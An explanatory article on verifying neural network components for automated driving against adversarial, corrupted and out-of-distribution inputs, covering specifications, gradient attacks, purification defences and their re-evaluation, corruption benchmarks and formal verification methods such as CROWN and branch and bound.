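# Verifying Learned Components Against Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Inputs

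## What does it mean to verify a learned component?

A learned component is a trained neural network that does one job inside a larger system. Automated driving, for example, uses such networks to read traffic signs, detect other vehicles and find the lane. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes manipulated inputs as a threat to all of these tasks. Verifying a component means establishing that its output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set, including inputs it has never been given. The field exists because a high score on a test set doesn't show how a network behaves on images slightly different from the ones in that set. It takes much of its vocabulary from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

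A car might process its camera frames with two networks. A restoration network estimates the clean image from a grainy or blurred frame, and a perception network then assigns that estimate a label such as "stop sign". Failures of either are hard to notice from the output alone, because a restored image can be sharp but wrong, and a wrong label can have a high confidence score.

### Three ways an input can go wrong

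An adversary may alter the frame by choosing the most damaging change within some limit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that optimization could find barely perceptible changes that made image classifiers output wrong labels. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one experiment, a small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 2%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left the error at 2.2%, while optimized distortions of about the same size raised it to 100%.

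Restoration networks have the same weakness. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) reports attacks on networks that use a reference picture to enlarge a low-resolution one. The networks tolerated random noise at the chosen limit, but an optimized change lowered image quality by several decibels.

Noise, blur and weather degrade images without anyone targeting the network. They are milder than adversarial changes in that respect, but worse in that they can be large enough to notice. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) contrasts adversarial changes, which look like meaningless high-dimensional noise, with fog and blur, which impose a pattern on the whole image.

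A frame may also be sharp but show a scene unlike the training data, which is called distribution shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) splits this into semantic shift, where the object belongs to a class absent from training, and covariate shift, where the image comes from a different domain. The survey also counts rain and poor lighting as distribution shift, so the category overlaps with degradation. A practical way to separate the two is to ask whether the image has a clean version to compare it with. A noisy frame has one, at least in principle, but a photograph of a vehicle type absent from the training data does not. This difference matters a great deal when defining "a small change".

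(Tampering with the training data is a separate problem with its own proofs, which Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, work out for small models. Here the network is fixed and only its input varies.)

### Writing the requirement down

Before anyone can prove or refute a requirement, someone has to state it. A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and for a network f it demands:

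*for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.*

The specification requires every input in the perturbation set X to produce an output in the allowed set Y. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) expresses this as two predicates, one on the input and one on the output. Any x in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the specification.

The most studied specification is local robustness. A classifier computes one score per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Fix an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c. Let X be all images within distance ε of x₀, and let Y be all lists of scores in which c has the highest score. The specification requires that no change to x₀ of size ε or less alters the label.

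Here X is a norm ball, whose shape depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each colour channel of each pixel separately. On the 0 to 1 scale, ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. The ℓ2 norm limits the total Euclidean change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 72/255 allows one value to move by 72 steps, or all of them by about 1.3 steps each. Radii under the two norms are not comparable, because a corner of the 8/255 ℓ∞ ball lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 443/255 from the centre.

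Restoration networks have no label to hold constant, so Y is harder to choose. One could require every pixel of the restored image to stay within a tolerance τ of the restoration of x₀, or require the restored image to be close to the true scene, which is much more demanding. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) observes that robustness has a consistent definition for classifiers, but that for continuous outputs the definition depends on the application.

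### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "proved" for a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is hard to achieve because exact certification of local robustness is NP-complete, as Mangal and colleagues note, and in practice running times can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Many tools give up completeness and return "unknown" for some true properties.

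The scoring of the annual competition for these tools shows how much weight the field puts on soundness. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a tool earns ten points for a correct "proved" or "violated", gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The organizers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation must justify its claim, because anyone can check the alleged counterexample by running the network on it. A proof cannot be checked this quickly. It also concerns the network as a mathematical function, which the deployed program only approximates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this gap.

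### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs:

*L = the supremum of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs.*

For a restoration network, this is close to the full specification. If L is 1, an ℓ2 change of 72/255 in the camera frame changes the restored image by at most 72/255. Ordinary denoisers don't guarantee this limit. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) compares two ordinary denoisers, Restormer and DnCNN, with one designed never to magnify differences between inputs. As the adversarial perturbation grew, the outputs of the unconstrained networks changed much faster.

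If a classifier with Lipschitz constant L scores the correct class higher than the runner-up by M, no input change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than M/(√2·L) can alter the label (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*). The √2 is there because the same input change can lower the top score and raise the second-highest. With L = 1, a lead of 0.4 is just enough for a radius of 72/255.

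The exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy, because the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. These products grow quickly with depth. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of each of the eight main layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is nearly 800,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. They point out that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

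### Counting over a test set

A result for one image is weak evidence about a network, so researchers report shares of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Ideally, researchers would also report true robust accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly across the whole perturbation set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) calls checking the whole perturbation set computationally intractable in general, so researchers use two substitutes. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under the attacks that the researchers tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies for the whole perturbation set.

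On the same test set and perturbation set, these numbers come in a fixed order:

*certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.*

A sound verifier certifies only robust images, but if it is incomplete, it fails to certify some of them. Certified accuracy can therefore undercount robust images but never overcount them. A successful attack exhibits a real misclassification, but a failed one may have missed a misclassification that a better attack would find, so accuracy measured with attacks can err only by overcounting robust images.

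The width of the bracket varies enormously. For one of their networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Lai and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.1%. At an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, 69.7% of the images survive AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, and 55.3% carry a certificate. For about one image in seven, then, nobody knows. The same paper quotes a network from earlier literature, trained specifically to be easy to certify, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255: 35.4% under attack and 35.3% certified. That bracket is almost closed, but the clean accuracy is only 48.9%. (The two norms differ, so the figures do not rank the networks.)

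### Four kinds of evidence

"Robust" can rest on quite different foundations, and the cleanest way to tell them apart is to look at what each claim quantifies over.

A failed search for counterexamples covers only the inputs that the search visited. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 contains up to 17³⁰⁷² distinct digital images, a number with almost 3,800 digits. An attack that follows the network's gradients is far better than blind sampling at finding counterexamples, but its failure to find one still depends on the attack as well as the network. Mangal and colleagues stress that empirical robust accuracy depends on the date of the assessment, because a later attack may find counterexamples that earlier ones missed.

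A deterministic proof covers every x in X. It involves no probability, and it holds against any future attack that stays within X. It guarantees nothing outside X, which is usually a small ball around one image.

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer, also produces a certificate that covers a whole ball, but the certificate is based on a finite sample of noise and can be false if the sample is unlucky. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, define this kind of verification by a small failure probability α, for example 0.1%. Because the randomness is independent of the input, an adversary cannot pick an image for which the probability of a false certificate exceeds α. Over 10,000 test images, an α of 0.1% allows an average of at most ten false certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore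 calls the raw count "approximate" and shows how to turn it into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy that holds with high probability over the method's own sampling.

A statistical bound over a data distribution is a claim about the next image drawn from the same source as the test images. Mangal and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, to extend results from a test set to the distribution it came from. With 10,000 images, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured certified accuracy of 55.3% implies at least about 54.1% over the distribution. This holds only if the images are independent draws from that distribution and the network was not tuned on them. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build prediction sets with a chosen coverage rate, also gives a statistical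 guarantee of this kind.

Smoothing certificates and distributional bounds both come with phrases like "with probability 99.9%", but the probability refers to different things. In smoothing, it is over the noise that the method draws, and the claim is about one given image. In a distributional bound, it includes which image is drawn from the distribution. A perception network that is right on 99.9% of frames from a distribution may be wrong on one frame in a thousand, which at 30 frames a second is about one every half minute, and the bound does not rule out that all of those frames show stop signs in low sun.

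### What the specification leaves out

None of these methods supplies a specification that matches the harm one wants to avoid. People have to choose X and Y, and even a flawless proof doesn't prevent that harm if it proves the wrong property. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that outputs the same class for every image, which earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. Similarly, an image restoration network that returns the same grey picture for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless.

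Certified accuracy partly fixes this by also requiring the label to be correct, but it can only be measured where the correct label is known, and nobody knows it for frames captured on the road. A certificate for an incoming frame establishes that all images within ε of it get the same label. If an attacker changed the frame by no more than ε, the original would have received that label too. If the attacker changed it by more, the certified label may well be wrong, and Cullen and colleagues stress that the certificate doesn't indicate which case applies.

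Choosing X is even harder. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by nearly the full range. This puts the shifted image far outside the ball of radius 8/255 around the original, though a human viewer would see no difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that natural environments vary in ways that norm-bounded perturbations cannot capture. Ideally, X would contain every image that means the same to a person, which Mangal and colleagues argue nobody can specify formally. Using a second network to judge similarity does not help, since an adversary could fool both networks at once. They still defend norm balls as a minimum requirement. This seems right, though limited, because a perception network whose label flips under an invisible change has a defect regardless of how it handles other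 conditions, such as fog.

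## What can attacks and corruption tests show?

The easiest way to test a learned component against its specification is to look for a counterexample. Researchers either search for one with an optimizer, which makes the test an attack, or apply simulated noise, blur and weather to the inputs. Both methods work on networks of any size, as long as researchers can run them. Interpreting a search that finds no counterexample is much harder.

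### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. A gradient-based attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly speaking an ascent, since the loss goes up). It starts at a random point in the norm ball B around an image with true label y and repeats one step:

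*xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).*

For each colour value in the image, the gradient ∇L shows how a small increase in that value would change the loss. The attacker moves the value by α in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The projection Proj_B then moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at 128 and always moves upward reaches 136 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there.

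Tiny changes do so much damage because their effects add up. Suppose all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image affect the loss equally strongly, some upward and some downward. If each value moves by ε in its harmful direction, the loss rises, to a first approximation, by 3,072 times the effect of a single value. If each moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only about √3072 ≈ 55 times the effect of one value. The optimized change therefore changes the loss about 55 times as much as noise of the same size. This fits the gap between noise and optimized distortions that Szegedy and colleagues found in their digit classifier.

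PGD can fail to find a misclassified image even when the ball contains one, so its failure doesn't prove that the model is robust. It searches locally, so it can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss. Restarting from other random points helps with this, but not if the gradient is useless.

### When the gradient misleads

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point, an effect researchers call gradient masking. The network may still be as fragile as before, because changes that push a pixel across a rounding threshold still alter its input.

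*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined how common masked gradients were among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It covered nine defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the defence, excluding papers with proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some randomized the input, and some chained so many network evaluations that the gradient exploded or vanished.

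The remedies were fairly simple. For a step without a derivative, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). If the step only cleans the image, the approximation can be the identity function, because a cleaned image resembles its input. For a randomized defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues stayed within the perturbation limits set in each defence's paper. Tested without added adversarial training, six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh to 55%.

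Both defences without masked gradients used adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255.

The same paper lists checks for masking. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attacker who can see the gradient should beat one who can't. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else. If any of these checks fails, the attack is broken, and its failure to fool the model is not evidence of robustness. Masking is still possible even if every check passes.

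### Fitting the attack to the defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the specific defence. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over the baseline network.

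The fault was usually in the design of the test. Many teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Others maximized a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimizer would have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not show what share of all published defences would fail. However, they fixed the list in advance and reported every case, and every team that replied to them acknowledged that the attacks worked.

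*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports the same pattern in defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. When the attacker knew it, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than the sampling error.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

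Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but building one by hand for each network is impractical when comparing a hundred networks. The usual compromise is AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks without manual tuning and counts an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four.

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each network's AutoAttack result but ranks networks by their lowest known robust accuracy, which may come from a different attack. It accepts only networks for which AutoAttack is a reasonable test, so it excludes defences that randomize or run an optimization loop on each input. Such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

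In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its training set included 300 million synthetic images, but an attacker can still make it misclassify roughly one in five of the images it normally gets right.

The second-place entry shows that a standard attack can overestimate robustness. It uses the same kind of adversarially trained network and adds MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations inside the network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, an apparent record, but an attack that uses a BPDA approximation of the operator lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where the entry's accuracy falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the top entry's 42.66%.

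In 2024, MeanSparse raised the record ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 59.56% to 59.64%. Given the results on the other two datasets, the lower number is safer to quote.

### A restoration network as a defence

RobustBench's rules exclude defenses that clean the image with a randomized restoration network before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. The method, DiffPure, first adds random noise to the image to mask the attacker's change. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On the usual scaling of pixel values, the noise in the CIFAR-10 experiments has a standard deviation of roughly 43/255, about five times the attacker's limit of 8/255. A big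 practical advantage is that the classifier needs no retraining.

Two theorems accompany the method, and neither amounts to a guarantee. One proves that the distribution of attacked images and the distribution of clean images come closer together as the noise increases, which implies nothing about any single image. The other bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one, with high probability, by the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is smallest when there is no noise at all, and then it equals the attacker's change. It therefore can't show that purification removes anything. (Diffusion denoisers do give real certificates when they form part of randomized smoothing, which is a different construction.)

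The evidence for DiffPure was empirical. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, they reported between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

Testing this defence properly requires a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory because it stores them all. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which uses little memory because it computes the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated directly,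 shortening the denoising process where necessary. Under PGD averaged over random draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct ones. They found that AutoAttack was weaker here, leaving accuracy at 63.60%.

BPDA does even worse, at about 81%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so the identity function approximates them reasonably well, whereas a diffusion purifier visibly alters even clean images.

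Several other groups ran similar tests. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds losses at intermediate denoising steps, while *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compute exact gradients by recalculating intermediate steps instead of storing them. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the earlier gradient code. In one case, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

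| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | PGD, exact gradients | 55.96% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, one purification | 48.05% |
| *DiffAttack* | Losses at intermediate steps | 46.88% |
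| Lee and Kim | PGD, direct backpropagation | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, exact gradients, 200 steps | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote over ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten purifications must be right | 17.19% |

The classifiers behind the purifier differ somewhat between papers. The tests are also small, with 512 images for Li and colleagues and 256 for Kassis and colleagues, so the sampling error is four to six percentage points either way. The four results between 45.8% and 48.1% therefore agree within sampling error, and their order in the table is not meaningful. Li and colleagues also doubled the number of PGD steps and, separately, the number of random draws. Neither change lowered the figure noticeably, which suggests that this kind of attack was already close to its limit.

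The last two rows measure something else. DiffPure adds new random noise on each pass, so the same image can be labeled correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing each image once understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits it. If an altered image fools a single pass 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

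Which row matters depends on the system around the component. A login system can block a user after ten attempts, but a spam filter usually can't stop anyone from trying again. A camera running at 30 frames a second gives an attacker ten attempts in a third of a second. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies is clearly better than trusting one, but it multiplies the amount of computation, which Nie and colleagues already considered too high for real-time use.

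Kassis and colleagues argue that the premise of purification is wrong because the denoiser is a trained network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. To show this, they also built an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. This result undercuts the broader claim that purification defends against unanticipated attacks, but it does not refute the claim at 8/255, because the perturbation set is different.

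*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same attack and much better results for its new purifier. DiffPure also did well in its first evaluation, so it seems wise to wait until someone else has attacked the new purifier.

### The cost of a fair test

A gradient error in an attack can make a defense look far more robust than it is. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a published robust accuracy of 92.67%. Attacking it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. When Kassis and colleagues enabled them, a majority vote over 128 copies was correct for 25.78% of images, and all 128 copies were labeled correctly for 2.73%.

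Their toolkit automates the gradient calculation for diffusion purifiers, which removes one source of error. Someone still has to choose the loss, the perturbation set and the rule for counting a success, so evaluation is not yet fully automated. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows what is now normal practice. It uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step as the main test of a purifier, and AutoAttack for comparison with adversarially trained networks.

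Testing a defence thoroughly can take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that took about 2,000 GPU hours and used a second network to imitate a purifier. A separate PGD test in the same paper started with 64 correctly classified images, and only nine (14.1%) were still classified correctly in the worst case. Few teams will spend that many GPU hours testing someone else's defence, so a high published accuracy may only mean that nobody has attacked the defence very hard.

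### Noise, blur and weather

Most bad frames come from rain, darkness or a cheap sensor, and an attack gives no idea of how often those cause errors. The usual test is ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of ImageNet's validation images. It has fifteen types of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. To score a network on corruption c, one adds up its error rates E over the severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

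*CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).*

The mean corruption error is the mean of the fifteen ratios. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. Yan and Yin include ImageNet-C in their table of attack methods and classify it as neither iterative nor targeted. It can reasonably be thought of as an attacker who tries the same 75 changes on every image without looking at the network.

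Average accuracy can hide a severe failure on one type of corruption. A network with 90% accuracy on fourteen corruptions and 30% on fog still averages 86%. For a vehicle that has to drive in fog, the 30% matters more than the average, so its specification should set a separate limit for each condition.

The fifteen corruptions are also public, so developers can train on them or on close relatives. A better score then shows that the network handles familiar corruptions, and only a test on corruptions kept out of training can show whether the gain carries over to others. Robustness to attacks transferred poorly when Nie and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks that shared an architecture but were each trained against a single kind of attack. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, 19.2% under ℓ2 attacks and 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the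 image. The network trained on bent images had 53.9% accuracy under bending and 0.1% under ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy may well drop less on unfamiliar corruptions, because they are not optimized against the network, but these results are a reason not to assume that robustness to one corruption, such as blur, brings robustness to another, such as glare.

Purification has this problem too, even though it is not trained on any particular attack. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

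### What a run without failures proves

Random tests do have one advantage over attacks, which is that a clean result supports a precise statistical claim. Suppose a perception network fails on an unknown share p of the frames from some distribution, and engineers test it on n frames drawn independently from that distribution. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this probability less than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean run, and excluding them gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

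*p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.*

With 3,000 frames and no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million frames without a failure.

The requirement that frames be drawn independently is easy to violate. Three thousand consecutive frames at 30 frames a second cover only 100 seconds of one road, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent draws. The bound also fails if engineers fix the network after each failure and then retest it on the same frames. Most importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the frames. A run without failures in dry daylight gives no bound for wet nights, and a bound from simulated fog applies only to fog as that simulator produces it.

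The bound is nearly worthless against an adversary, who does not draw images at random. Suppose that one in a million images in a norm ball fools the network. Then 3,000 random draws from the ball have a 99.7% chance of missing all such images, and even 100,000 draws have a 90% chance. An attacker with a usable gradient may find one in a few dozen steps.

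## How can software prove that a network tolerates every input in a set?

A verifier calculates with the whole perturbation set at once, whereas an attack tries one altered image at a time. The verifier derives bounds that contain every possible output for that set. If those bounds lie within the specification, the property is proved. Loose bounds are quick to compute but often too wide to prove the property, while exact bounds can take impractically long to compute.

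### Why exact answers are expensive

Much of this work concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, can efficiently find its worst output over a box of inputs. But a network with n neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns, which can be too many to check one by one.

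In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that extends linear programming to ReLU networks, and proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. The hardness comes from the fact that ReLU neurons can do logic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that encode 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron is enough to evaluate this clause:

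*1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).*

The result is 0 if p and q are false and r is true, and 1 for every other combination. A network can evaluate all the clauses this way and add up the results. Its inputs can also take values like 0.5, so further neurons compute p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The specification is then that no input made up only of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause. A counterexample is a solution of the formula, so a program that could decide all such specifications quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

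NP-completeness describes only the worst case. Four of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables.

Reluplex became known for its results on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Most of these never occur, because within a given region of flight states many neurons are stable, meaning always on or always off. Only the unstable neurons cause difficulty. Even so, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a time limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

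Work on ACAS Xu showed that exact proofs about whole regions of inputs were feasible for a network built for practical use. But that network has only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region itself into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes, whereas doing the same for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 2³⁰⁷².

### One small network, three methods

The main techniques can be compared on a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

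*a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x), y = 2a − b.*

The specification is y ≤ 0.5. In fact y is 0 for every x, because both neurons switch on at the same point and their contributions then cancel. The task is to derive this from the weights.

The simplest method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 2. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Reaching 2 would require a = 1 and b = 0, which no x produces together, but the intervals don't record how the two neurons are related.

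A second method keeps part of that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so 2a ≤ x + 1. For b, a valid lower line is b ≥ x, because 2x ≥ x when x is positive and 0 ≥ x when it isn't. Subtracting gives

*y = 2a − b ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1.*

This halves the bound, but 1 is still above 0.5.

The third method splits the range at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero, so y = 0. For x ≥ 0, a = x and b = 2x, so y = 2x − 2x = 0. The two halves cover every input, which proves the property.

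### Bounds for larger networks

The first method generalizes to interval bound propagation. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases c lie within a distance r of their midpoints μ, entry by entry, the layer's weighted sums lie within |W|r of Wμ + c, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The verifier applies ReLU to both ends of each interval and repeats the process for the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network, but each layer again ignores how its inputs depend on one another, and in a deep network the final intervals are often too wide to be useful.

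CROWN, a widely used form of the second method, works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron by a line. For an upper bound on the output, neurons with positive weights need upper lines and those with negative weights need lower lines, as a and b did in the example. If a neuron's sum x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

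*αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.*

Stable neurons need no approximation. CROWN substitutes layer by layer until it has a bound y ≤ g·x + h that depends only on the network's input x. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the maximum of the right side is g·x₀ + h plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of g replaces that sum. CROWN gets the limits l and u for each hidden neuron by first running the same procedure on that neuron.

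We can choose the slope α, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. In the example, the lower line for b is 2αx, and the resulting bound is y ≤ 1 + |1 − 2α|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give 2, which is no better than intervals, while a slope of ½ gives 1. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how α-CROWN optimizes all the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so poor optimization can make the result looser but not wrong.

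Some verifiers use zonotopes instead, which describe each neuron as a linear expression plus error terms that later neurons share. In the example, 2a becomes x + ½ ± ½, and b becomes the same expression with an independent error. The x terms cancel, so the upper bound on y is again 1. PyRAT and CORA, two of the tools in the competition, use zonotopes.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound automates the third method. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem, and if this doesn't prove the property, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is exactly linear in each subproblem, which usually tightens the bounds on later neurons. The verifier keeps splitting any subproblem it can't prove. If all branches end in a proof, the property holds for every input in the set. If exact bounds still show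 a violation after every neuron in a branch has been fixed, the counterexample is real.

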